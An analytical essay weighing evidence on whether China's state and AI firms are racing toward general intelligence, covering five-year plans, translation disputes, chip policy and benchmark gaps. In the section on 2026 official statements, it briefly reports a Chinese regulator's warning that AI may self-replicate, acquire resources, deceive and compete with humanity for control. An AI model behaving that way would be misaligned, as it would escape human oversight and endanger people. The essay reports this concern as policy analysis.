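AI Plus, the State Council's plan of August 2025, is mostly about using AI. In CSET's translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), the plan covers science, industry, consumption, daily life, government and international cooperation. By 2027, the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 per cent, and by 2030 their adoption rate should exceed 90 per cent. The State Council doesn't say what these are percentages of. If every phone sold from the start of 2026 counted as a smart device, and people replaced their phones every four years, such phones would make up 100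 per cent of sales at the end of 2027 but only half of the phones in use. The government would have met its target by the first measure and missed it by the second. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay in American Affairs, applies the 70 per cent to the "deep integration" of AI with six areas, which would be a different target.

Local officials have adopted the numbers anyway. The Chongqing Municipal Government's AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), repeats the 90 per cent target and adds one for the size of the local industry. According to American Affairs, provincial and city officials win promotion by delivering visible results in sectors the central government has chosen, so such a target can affect their behaviour even if nobody can measure it properly.

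AI Plus also supports research on several approaches to new model designs, as well as "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Both could help China build general intelligence, but also cheaper and better models for factories. The plan's targets do not include general intelligence.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, comes closest to naming general intelligence as a goal. After encouraging innovation in AI agents, robots and other fields, the plan calls on the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", as translated in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post's writer notes that this takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and suspects that the plan's drafters don't understand what they are writing about. The drafters may instead understand general intelligence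 but not expect it soon.

Still, Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. AI as a whole has also risen in importance. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the 2021 plan. Another contributor, Johanna Costigan, notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, leaves out general AI. She infers that Chinese leaders regard it as a longer-term aim.

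The plan's wording supports her view. The government will "explore" paths to general AI but "seize the commanding heights of AI industrial applications", as American Affairs translates another passage. The plan also promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Chinese leaders are plainly competing, but most of the goals they have specified are industrial.

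### A Chinese term with two translations

The term in the five-year plan is 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the first two mean "general" or "general-purpose". The term can therefore mean a machine that matches people across the range of intellectual work, or just a system that handles many tasks instead of one. A chatbot, unlike a face-recognition program, is general-purpose in the second sense.

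How the term is read affects the argument because a government racing to build general intelligence should name it as a goal. If the term means AGI, the Chinese government has at least begun to do so. If it means general-purpose AI, Chinese companies already sell many such products, and a promise to explore its development is a promise to keep improving them.

The best evidence for the modest meaning is from 2023. That spring, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the Politburo, a small group of the Communist Party's top leaders, called for the development of 通用人工智能. ChinaTalk's Believer argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI, since everybody was talking about it. The Skeptic replies that party newspapers usually clarify such announcements, and that a People's Daily article did so a couple of months later. The article contrasted "specialized" with "general-purpose" AI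 and described the second as being in its early stages. It is good evidence of what officials meant in 2023, when large language models were new to them, but weaker evidence of what they meant three years later.

However, an English-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), describes the draft five-year plan as exploring "artificial general intelligence". This makes it hard to blame the AGI reading on foreigners who can't read Chinese, though Xinhua's translator may simply have used the usual equivalent. Costigan translates the same clause from the Chinese as "general-purpose AI". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis, considers both versions possible and warns that the Chinese term need not have the connotations of "AGI".

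Researchers have also defined the same Chinese term in different ways. In 2022 Hannas and colleagues rejected "AGI" as a translation because it ties the idea to human intelligence. After looking at hundreds of Chinese documents, they concluded that the term refers to more broadly capable AI, which might be below, at or above the human level. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), written by three of the same researchers and one new co-author, defines general AI as matching or exceeding most human cognitive skills and calls it China's "state-sponsored goal". Whether researchers describe the government as funding advanced AI or as aiming at human-level AI therefore depends partly on which definition they use.

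The same problem affects claims about when the Chinese effort began. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* quotes the phrase "data-driven general artificial intelligence" from the 2017 plan and concludes that, in the Party's vocabulary, frontier AI has always included AGI models. DigiChina translates what is apparently the same phrase as "data-driven common AI", which appears in a list of research topics under the heading of big data. Even if Jamestown's translation is better, one research topic among dozens can't show that general intelligence was central to the plan.

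A correct translation would reveal less about the government's aims than either side hopes, because a government can use the word AGI in its fullest sense and spend very little on it, or avoid the word while building the world's largest computing cluster.

### The case that Beijing has other priorities

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, make the sceptical case in The Wire China. They write that most of the government's influential advisers don't believe AGI is imminent and regard current methods as a promising step that will probably not be enough. They also think it is unclear whether China's top leaders even want AGI as Americans define it. Those leaders do want economic growth that depends less on cheap exports, and AI in factories, hospitals and offices would help with that now. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see no sign of a Manhattan-type project.

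If the advisers do hold those views, the Chinese government does not believe the first premise of the racing argument, that somebody can build general intelligence soon. It could then sensibly fund some long-term research and put most of its effort into diffusion. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati likewise describes the new plan as a bet on self-reliance and diffusion.

Spending and computing power are more reliable evidence of the government's aims than the terms it uses. After the Politburo's announcement in 2023, the industry ministry included 通用人工智能 (general AI) in a round of research funding, grouping it with humanoid robots and the metaverse. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the projects aimed to have data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, about a hundredth of an American cluster of 100,000. The Believer's best financial evidence is the Bank of China's promise, in January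 2025, of 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) for AI over five years. That is $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, an American data-centre project led by OpenAI. The bank's money also has to cover robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing.

The strongest sceptical point is that China had not concentrated the chips it already owned. The Skeptic estimates that it added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but they were scattered among small data centres, many of them underused. The Believer answers that Chinese laboratories would build large clusters if American export controls didn't keep the best chips from them. The controls could explain why China has fewer good chips, but they explain much less well why the state let local governments spread the available ones so thinly.

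The five-year plan tries to fix the waste. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that a national computing network would send jobs to data centres with spare capacity, and that Beijing wants more control over where local governments build new ones. This is a kind of centralisation, but it differs from a crash programme to build general intelligence. The network would help thousands of customers use scattered machines more efficiently, while training a frontier model requires a great many chips with very fast connections between them. The plan's call to explore "ultra-large" clusters is closer to what a state racing to general intelligence would do. However, Paul Triolo, another contributor, lists it next to lower computing costs for small and medium-sized firms, which would hardly be a priority for such a state.

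The plan also gives companies a larger role than they would have in a Manhattan Project. According to Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, leading firms will have more freedom to choose their technical approaches and partners on state-funded projects. Charles Sun, a fellow at Yale, writes that the state influences firms through subsidies and government purchasing rather than directing them to build specific models.

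Sceptics sometimes cite regulation as well. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to release it to the public. This is weak evidence against a race, because a company can keep training its next model while it waits. The delay shows that Chinese officials put political control ahead of quick sales, but a government racing in secret might do that too.

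### The case that general AI is already a state goal

Jamestown's article replies most directly to the sceptics, arguing that the Chinese government doesn't have to choose between diffusion and AGI because it is combining them in a single state-directed effort. The two aims are compatible in principle. Factories that use AI produce revenue and data, which help developers train better models, so a government could spread AI widely as a step towards general intelligence. The plans for chips and computing power would help with either aim.

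The weakness of this theory is that almost any Chinese policy on AI would count in its favour. Support for a computing cluster would show that China wants AGI, and support for computerised tractors would show that it is laying the foundations for AGI. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to find something the state did for general AI that it would have had no reason to do for industry.

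Hannas and colleagues come closest to finding evidence that the Chinese government is aiming at general intelligence. In May 2023 the city of Beijing, where much of the country's research on large models takes place, issued measures to develop "general artificial intelligence technology systems". Most of the relevant section concerns large language models, but the last item calls for "new paths". These include embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world, and research on how neurons connect and encode information, to inspire new artificial networks. The neuron research has no obvious use in a factory in the next few years. The city also has a Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose director founded it in the belief that large language models are a dead end.

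In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice-president of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that China must explore the development of general AI "in multiple ways". The clause that appeared in the five-year plan two years later has similar wording, so it is probably more than rhetoric. It fits an existing research policy. Wu had in mind a much broader range of technology than chatbots, including robots and groups of cooperating machines.

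This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state fund research on general AI and take the goal seriously. It is weak evidence of a race, and is partly evidence against one. A government that expected general intelligence within two or three years would put its scarce chips and scientists into the method that looked closest to working. Dividing them among brain-inspired networks, robots and language models makes more sense for a government that is unsure which method will work and thinks it has time to find out. Chinese planners may instead hope to overtake the United States with a method that American companies have neglected. Hannas and colleagues take that danger seriously enough to recommend that the American government fund alternative methods. But relying on a method that is unlikely to work would make little sense if Chinese planners expected the race to end soon.

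ChinaTalk's Believer also cites signs of interest among China's top leaders. Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed President Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was in transition from "weak AI to strong AI", and called AI a "strategic commanding height in great power competition". After DeepSeek's success, its chief executive met both Xi and the premier, Li Qiang. The Skeptic replies that Xi and Li meet many technology executives, and that hardware firms had the best seats. The discussions with Li resulted in a reference to AI Plus and to AI-equipped phones and computers.

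ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic made the stronger case, especially on government policy, and found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. American Affairs takes a middle position, arguing that the central government has not settled on a single approach and is letting several develop, though it also finds new reasons to think that party officials take superintelligence seriously. This view fits the published plans better than Jamestown's claim that AGI has become central or the claim that Beijing has no interest in it.

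### How much does official silence prove?

Governments have hidden weapons programmes before, as China did with its first atomic bomb. American Affairs itself warns that there is no reason to take the Chinese documents at face value. When the Skeptic quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's promise that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", the Believer dismisses it as diplomatic rhetoric, and it may well be. The same doubt should apply to the aggressive passages. Chorzempa finds phrases in the five-year plan about storming "heavily fortified positions", but these are standard in Chinese planning and don't prove a race.

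How much silence should change someone's mind depends on how often a racing government would stay silent. Suppose a reader begins by thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that China is racing to AGI. Suppose also that a racing government would leave the goal out of its plans half the time, and that a government with no such aim would leave it out 90 per cent of the time. Then finding no such goal in the plans lowers the chance to

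(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 19 per cent

If a racing government would hide its goal 90 per cent of the time, the Chinese government's silence gives no information, and the chance that it is racing stays at 30 per cent.

The absence of a large, concentrated computing project can be stronger evidence, because such a project is harder to hide. If outsiders would miss a real project one time in five, and would find nothing 95 per cent of the time if no project existed, then finding nothing lowers the same reader's estimate from 30 per cent to about 8. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the sceptics' evidence about scattered chips deserves more weight than their evidence about wording. The chip evidence is older, however, since ChinaTalk's figures are from early 2025, before AI Plus and the new five-year plan called for much larger clusters.

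Another reason to doubt that the public plans conceal the main effort is that they are working instructions as well as publicity. The central government relies on provinces and cities to supply land, power, subsidies and data centres, and local officials read the plans to learn what will earn them credit. If the goal were secret, these officials couldn't compete to deliver it, and the central government would lose its usual method of mobilising the country. It could still run a project through a few laboratories or the armed forces.

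Outsiders are most likely to miss a smaller project of that kind. Hannas and colleagues admitted in 2022 that they might have overlooked something in a provincial laboratory or "hiding in plain sight". Satellite pictures and electricity bills would not reveal a new method that needed few chips. But this possibility gives little support to the usual American argument for racing, which is about who will have the most computing power.

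### What Chinese officials said in 2026

Chinese officials spoke more bluntly about AI as the year went on. In an article published in state media on 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution." He also described it as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to a paraphrase in a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint (2026). Chen warned that AI could threaten Communist Party rule, infrastructure, data and the military, especially if foreign adversaries exploited it.

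Chen's article is strong evidence that a senior official considers AI decisive in the rivalry, but it doesn't show that he means general intelligence. A security minister has reason to worry about existing AI, which can find flaws in software and help foreign spies. He also runs a ministry that becomes more important as threats multiply. If AI is the main battleground, a country can compete through industrial robots, cyberattacks and exports as well as through a superintelligent machine. China Electronics News (2026), a trade newspaper, argued in August that global competition in AI had already moved from technical performance to whole industrial ecosystems.

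In a speech at a national AI conference in July, Xi said AI should always remain under human control. He also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above that of others, which the Journal took as a reference to American chip controls. His call for human control is compatible with many beliefs about the future, since he could have been thinking of runaway superintelligence or of chatbots that criticise the Party.

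The cyberspace regulator has been more specific in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The 2025 version warns that AI may undergo "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence", acquire outside resources, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. This scenario closely resembles the intelligence explosion that Good described, and the warning weakens the common claim that Chinese officials have never taken the idea seriously. The 2026 version, published the day after Chen's article, adds that AI is increasingly able to carry out tasks for people, act in the physical world and deceive.

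ChinaTalk's Believer argued that nobody would worry about existential risk from AI without believing in transformative AI. That inference is fair, but it doesn't show that China is racing to build general intelligence. A regulator may list a danger it considers remote, and one that expected a sudden leap in AI soon would have a reason to slow its own developers. According to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, the only risks the plan gives as examples are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, while it repeatedly discusses AI's effect on jobs.

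The government reacted more like a competitor when Anthropic revealed Mythos, its model for finding security flaws. According to the Journal, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August the developer Z.AI claimed it had. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed such appeals as fearmongering meant to hold China back. China was certainly trying to catch up in a dangerous frontier ability, but any government, whatever it thought about AGI, would want that ability once a rival had it, to protect its own networks and attack other people's.

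### Which signs of a race can be seen in China?

A government that accepted the racing argument would name general intelligence as a goal, concentrate its computing power, guard its model weights and try to keep advanced chips from its rival. China can do little directly to keep chips from the United States, since the best ones are American designs, so the better test is how hard it tries to get chips for itself.

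| Sign of a race | What can be seen in China | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming general intelligence as a goal | A clause about exploring it, without a date or definition | Long-term research policy |
| Concentrating computing power | Plans for very large clusters and a shared national network, but no known crash programme | Making better use of scarce chips |
| Getting as many advanced chips as possible | Heavy support for Chinese chipmakers, but limits on American imports | Self-reliance |
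| Guarding model weights | Official support for publishing them | Spreading AI and gaining influence abroad |
| Matching a rival's new abilities | Pressure on companies after Mythos | Defence and espionage |

China's chip policy is the clearest sign that the government doesn't expect a decisive race in the next few years. In 2026 it held up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips after the US government had approved their sale. A government that thought general intelligence would arrive by 2028 and decide which country dominates the world would have let the chips in at once. Chinese officials may fear hidden weaknesses in American chips, or want to protect Huawei's market. Both reasons for refusing the chips make far more sense in a contest that will last decades than in one that is nearly over.

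Official support for open models is further evidence of this. AI Plus promotes open-source AI, and according to American Affairs the city of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, pays companies 1 million yuan for publishing a model and five times as much for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. A state that considered the weights of its best models as important as weapons designs would not pay companies to publish them. The policy could change quickly if Chinese models took the lead. Chorzempa also notes that the five-year plan does not stop companies such as Alibaba from keeping their models closed.

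The evidence for a race is stronger in the first two rows. General AI has risen from a research topic to a line in the country's main planning document, and plans for computing power have grown. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) also reported a proposal to use the "national system" to mobilise resources for AI, a phrase that recalls how China built its nuclear bomb. But the same sentence gives priority to "application-oriented innovation". ChinaTalk suggested that a radical concentration of resources, together with a change of tone in public statements, would be a sign that China had begun to race. The tone had changed somewhat by September 2026, but the published record contains no comparable change in how the state uses its money and chips.

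On this evidence, the Chinese government wants to lead the world in AI and supports research on general intelligence, but it isn't organising its policy around achieving it first. The fourth premise of the racing argument is therefore false as a description of China's published policy, but may still be true as a forecast. The government could change course within months if an American breakthrough convinced it that general intelligence was near. A serious Chinese attempt at AGI also wouldn't have to begin with a government decision, since the five-year plan gives leading companies more say over what they build.

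## What are Chinese AI companies aiming at, and how far behind are they?

The leaders of several Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build general intelligence, and some talk about superintelligence. They have far less money and computing power than the leading American laboratories. In late 2026 most estimates put their best public models six to nine months behind, although a comparison of test scores can make the gap look as small as 3 per cent.

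### What their leaders say

Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, has said, "Our destination is AGI", according to ChinaTalk. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that in at least one meeting with investors in 2026 he pledged to pursue AGI and keep developing open-source models, and that his managers put research ahead of short-term sales. Such a pledge may put investors off, so it is better evidence of his aims than a slogan for the press. But Liang could take that risk. He still owned more than 80 per cent of the company in June, according to filings cited in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

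A purported transcript of an investor meeting, which spread on the Chinese internet in July 2026, gives a fuller account of Liang's thinking. The consultancy Momentum Works translated parts of it in its newsletter, The Low Down. Liang has not confirmed that it is genuine, and Bloomberg had not verified it. DeepSeek temporarily suspended its next fundraising, partly because online reports of his remarks had frustrated him, but either a real leak or a forgery could have frustrated him.

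In the transcript, Liang says that the path to AGI has "no critical point", though progress may become non-linear as AI speeds up AI research. DeepSeek therefore wants each model to help its staff build the next one, and treats usefulness to everyone else as secondary. Liang sees continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from experience after training, as the main obstacle. He expects general intelligence to follow easily once somebody solves it, but says nobody has a method that works. If the transcript is genuine, DeepSeek is deliberately trying to strengthen the core loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which better AI makes AI research more productive. But the gradual path Liang describes gives less support to the idea that whoever reaches AGI first will suddenly leave everyone else behind.

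Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the retail and cloud-computing company Alibaba, said in February 2025 that AGI was now its "primary objective", Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that because wages make up about half of global GDP, AI that could do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. In a speech that September, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he described three stages on the way to superintelligence. AI first learns from what people have written, then acts in the world on their behalf, and finally improves itself by gathering its own data and upgrading its own design. "Once that singularity is crossed," he said, technology will advance faster than anyone can imagine. ChinaTalk (2025) called the speech the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company.

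Much of the speech was about cloud computing. Wu predicted that the world might have only five or six enormous AI clouds and presented Alibaba's as a contender. Alibaba rents out computing power, so it has an interest in forecasting huge demand for it. Wu did not mention the United States or suggest that one country had to reach superintelligence first.

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), has said his company researches superintelligence and how to keep it aligned, with an "aim to lead the world". Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". ChinaTalk collected both remarks in early 2025, along with some dissent. Robin Li of Baidu said the most powerful AI was still far from AGI, and 01.AI, another Chinese start-up, had retreated from building its own foundation models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* judges that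 Chinese companies discuss AGI less than American ones do, with Liang and Wu among the exceptions. Tang and Yang are exceptions too, so belief in AGI is common among the companies that build China's best models, even if it is rare in the industry as a whole.

### What they sell and what they can spend

These companies earn little by American standards. Z.ai's revenue doubled every year since 2022 to reach $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. The Information put DeepSeek's annualised revenue at $400 million or more during the company's second fundraising. Anthropic's was reportedly over a hundred times DeepSeek's by the end of July 2026. DeepSeek charges businesses for access to its models but offers its chatbot for free. Bloomberg Intelligence thinks a price war could keep the Chinese AI industry unprofitable until 2030, according to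 The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

Comparisons of capital are less precise than they look. *中美正在建设两个不同的人工智能世界* (邱, 2026) reports figures for 2025 from Stanford University's AI Index, which compares private investment in the two countries. The fundraising totals come from The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* and from Fan and Li's figure for DeepSeek's first round.

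| Resource | China | United States | Why the figures are not like for like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $12.4 billion | $285.9 billion | The Chinese figure may miss state funds, local governments and state-owned firms |
| Money raised by one laboratory, to October 2026 | DeepSeek: about $22 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic: over $100 billion each | DeepSeek lived on Liang's own wealth until 2026 |
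| Infrastructure spending by one cloud company | Alibaba: about $17.5 billion a year, planned in 2025 for three years | Amazon: about $220 billion, planned for 2026 | Amazon's total includes warehouses, and the years differ |

No plausible correction would close these gaps. Even if the Stanford index had missed four-fifths of Chinese investment, the true figure would be $62 billion, less than a quarter of the American one.

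In the disputed transcript, Liang says that the government won't give him a single cent. But a state AI fund invested in DeepSeek's first round. iFeng's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) reports that the fund holds its shares directly and can vote, whereas Tencent and other outside investors invested through a partnership that Liang controls and have no vote. Liang kept about two-thirds of the company after the second round, so the state's shares give it a vote but not control.

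DeepSeek also has far fewer staff than Anthropic, and if the transcript is right, half of its core researchers now spend their time labelling data. Liang says that expert labelling costs as much in China as in the United States, and that his company can't afford to buy as much of it as American companies do. According to 邱, about 38 per cent of leading AI researchers in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, but American institutions employed about 59 per cent of all leading researchers.

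### Huawei chips and rented ones

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. These chips are much weaker than those in the largest American clusters, so comparing chip counts would overstate DeepSeek's computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts the speed of Huawei's forthcoming 950DT at 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. If DeepSeek used the 950DT, its 160,000 chips would have the same peak speed as 6,400 to 9,100 Rubins.

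The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. The Huawei chip moves 4 terabytes a second and the Rubin about 20, so by this measure the cluster would equal roughly 30,000 Rubins. It would therefore be relatively better at running finished models for customers than at training new ones. Both calculations use manufacturers' maximum figures and ignore software and the links between chips, which affect how much of that speed a developer can use.

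Moonshot rents its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers, which makes it vulnerable to the November 2026 US rule on remote access. Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs and Distillation Crackdown Slow Chinese AI Models* cites a person familiar with the company who says the usual six months between its major models could stretch to a year or more if it lost all foreign computing power. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might appear around the middle of 2027. Z.ai has missed a November launch date for GLM-5.5, and the rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

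Chips are only part of the reason for the delay at Z.ai. American companies have also become better at preventing Chinese developers from training models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. etnet's *路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the same Reuters report, adds that Moonshot has turned to distilling models from Google and Meta because those from Anthropic and OpenAI have become harder to use. That claim rests on one unnamed source. Moonshot said in July that the gains in its previous model, Kimi K3, came from architectural changes, not distillation.

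A shortage of computing power also limits what Chinese researchers can try. According to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that Chinese companies used most of their computing power to deliver current projects, while companies such as OpenAI had plenty left for exploring new designs. If he is right, the shortage most restricts the speculative research that might lead to general intelligence.

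### The case for giving AI a body

Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will ever be enough for general intelligence. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, compares such models to a parrot, which can repeat speech without understanding it. He contrasts the parrot with a crow that learns to drop nuts in front of cars and collect them when the traffic stops. The crow learns from few examples, works out cause and effect for itself, and acts because it wants to eat. Zhu thinks general intelligence requires all three abilities. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University who won the Turing Award, said in 2023 that general AI would need a physical body to interact with the real world.

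They argue that text is a summary of the world by people who already understand it. A summary leaves out whatever its writers took for granted, such as how hard to grip a wet glass. A system that only reads can learn which events people mention together, but it can't test whether one causes the other, as a robot can by pushing the glass and seeing what happens.

Alibaba's Wu thinks AI must learn from the physical world to surpass people. He says it has improved fastest in writing, mathematics and programming, where people created the knowledge and wrote it down. Car designers, by contrast, work from surveys of what drivers say they want, and Wu thinks AI could do better than they do if it had all the raw data from the cars themselves. For this, AI would need sensors and connections more than a body.

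In the transcript, Liang also expects DeepSeek to end up with embodied AI. He reasons that most people need help with physical tasks such as providing food, clothing and housing, so AI that does human labour will need robots. He thinks a company can build general intelligence first and put it into machines afterwards, whereas Zhu and Yao see physical experience as part of how a system becomes general.

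The main evidence against Zhu and Yao is the progress of language models, which have reached gold-medal standard in mathematics without physical experience. Simulations may also supply some of the missing experience more cheaply than robots. But success in mathematics would be expected if Wu is right, since mathematics is almost entirely written down. It therefore doesn't settle whether the same method will work for tasks that depend on physical skill. Whether AGI needs a body also depends on how it is defined. DeepMind's scale excludes physical tasks, so a system could reach its top level without one. If Zhu and Yao are right, the American lead in computing power matters less than it seems, and China's ability to make robots cheaply matters more.

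### How researchers measure the gap

Some researchers measure the gap in months, by finding when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines benchmark results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, made a similar estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, as reported by Inc. Russia. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated the lag on cyber tasks. Mozilla compared open-weight models with the frontier, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Other comparisons, including those by Stanford, Bloomberg Intelligence and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, give the gap as a difference in scores.

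| Source and date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| NIST, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Two Chinese models, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
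| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the American frontier | 4 months |
| Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | Top American and Chinese models | 2.7 per cent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, October 2026 | Top American and Chinese scores on LiveBench | 3 per cent (83.4 and 81.1) |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Best public American and Chinese models | 65 and 47 points |

Epoch has also put open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. People sometimes quote this as China's lag, but some open-weight models are American and some Chinese models are closed. When the best open-weight model is Chinese, as it was in late 2026, China's lag can't be longer than the open-weight lag on the same tests. Figures of four months for open models and seven for Chinese ones must therefore come from different tests or periods.

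### Why 3 per cent can be seven months

A gap in scores becomes a gap in time when it is divided by the speed of the leaders:

lag in months = gap in points / points the leaders gain per month

The best score on Epoch's index has recently risen by roughly 14 points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lag is about 8 points, only about 5 per cent of the 152 scored by the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If progress doubled in speed, the same 8-point gap would be a lag of three and a half months.

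Percentages are especially misleading on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Stanford's 2025 index used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and choose the better one. Ratings there work as they do in chess, and the best models had around 1,500 points in early 2026. If the 2.7 per cent refers to the same ratings, it is about 40 points, and the leader's expected share of wins is

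1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56 per cent

People would then prefer the American answer 56 times in 100. Adding 1,000 to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but reduce the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent. The ratings also stay close because many everyday questions are easy enough for both models to answer well, so an extra seven months of progress makes little difference to those answers.

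Scores also bunch near the top of a test. On LiveBench, which has a maximum of 100, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash fell 18.9 points short of full marks and the best Anthropic model fell 16.6 short. DeepSeek's model lost about 14 per cent more points than the leader, although its score was only 3 per cent lower. The Business Times adds that just three of the 15 best models were Chinese, so one strong model made China's industry as a whole look closer than it was. Artificial Analysis reported a much wider gap in November, after newer American models had been released and its tests had changed, including by giving more weight to hallucinations (false answers given with confidence). The wider gap doesn't show that Chinese models got worse in the seven weeks after Bloomberg Intelligence's report.

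The choice of tests can also favour a developer. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. Z.ai claimed that its GLM-5.2 was about as capable at coding as Anthropic's recent models, whereas CAISI found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Both can be right if coding is what the model does best. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many laboratories buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail, and the later GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading American models despite its high scores. American companies also buy such data, so the practice inflates scores in both countries.

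Estimates in months also have a weakness, because the lag grows between releases. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each one matches the American models of six months earlier. The company is six months behind on release day and almost twelve months behind on the day before its next release. If the interval doubles to a year, as Moonshot fears, the lag grows to almost eighteen months by the day before the next release. Releases by other Chinese companies would keep the national lag shorter than that. All the estimates also depend on models that outsiders can test, and American laboratories have withheld some of their strongest systems.

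A lag of six to nine months fits the recent evidence best. Epoch's autumn comparison gives the lower figure, and Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of up to nine months if the restrictions on chips and distillation remain effective. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure shows that Chinese companies can come very close on familiar tasks, but it reveals little about whether they can match the newest American abilities.

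### Different aims or too few chips?

A company that doubted AGI and one that couldn't afford to pursue it would both build efficient models, train on small clusters and look for paying customers early. Brookings attributes the Chinese approach partly to scarce chips and money and partly to government policy, which favours adoption. How Chinese companies behave when their resources change is therefore better evidence of their aims than their restraint is.

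DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all evidently want more computing power than they have. When DeepSeek raised large sums for the first time, it planned a very large cluster. When the November rule threatened Moonshot's supply, the company looked for more computing power in Europe and prepared to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model it released in November. Some of the extra power would serve customers, so this doesn't prove that the companies would spend it on general intelligence, but lack of interest is a poor explanation for their small clusters.

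The Chinese government's restraint is harder to explain by a chip shortage, since it delayed imports of H200 chips that the American government had approved. It is therefore fair to say that most of the state is not racing, but this isn't true of companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have named general intelligence as their goal. It is less clear whether they are racing the United States. Wu's reasons are commercial, Liang's are mostly scientific, and both men also have many Chinese competitors. Liang may not expect to reach general intelligence first. The Chinese press reported that he had told investors that his industry depends on Nvidia chips and persistently lags behind the United States.

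## Has American talk of a race changed what China does?

American actions have changed Chinese behaviour more visibly than American talk of a race has. Chip controls gave Chinese companies strong reasons to use domestic chips, train models more efficiently and publish them. There is much less evidence that the talk had an effect of its own, and it consists mostly of remarks by a few officials and specialists. The effects of the talk and the controls are hard to separate because the people who talk about the race often also propose the controls.

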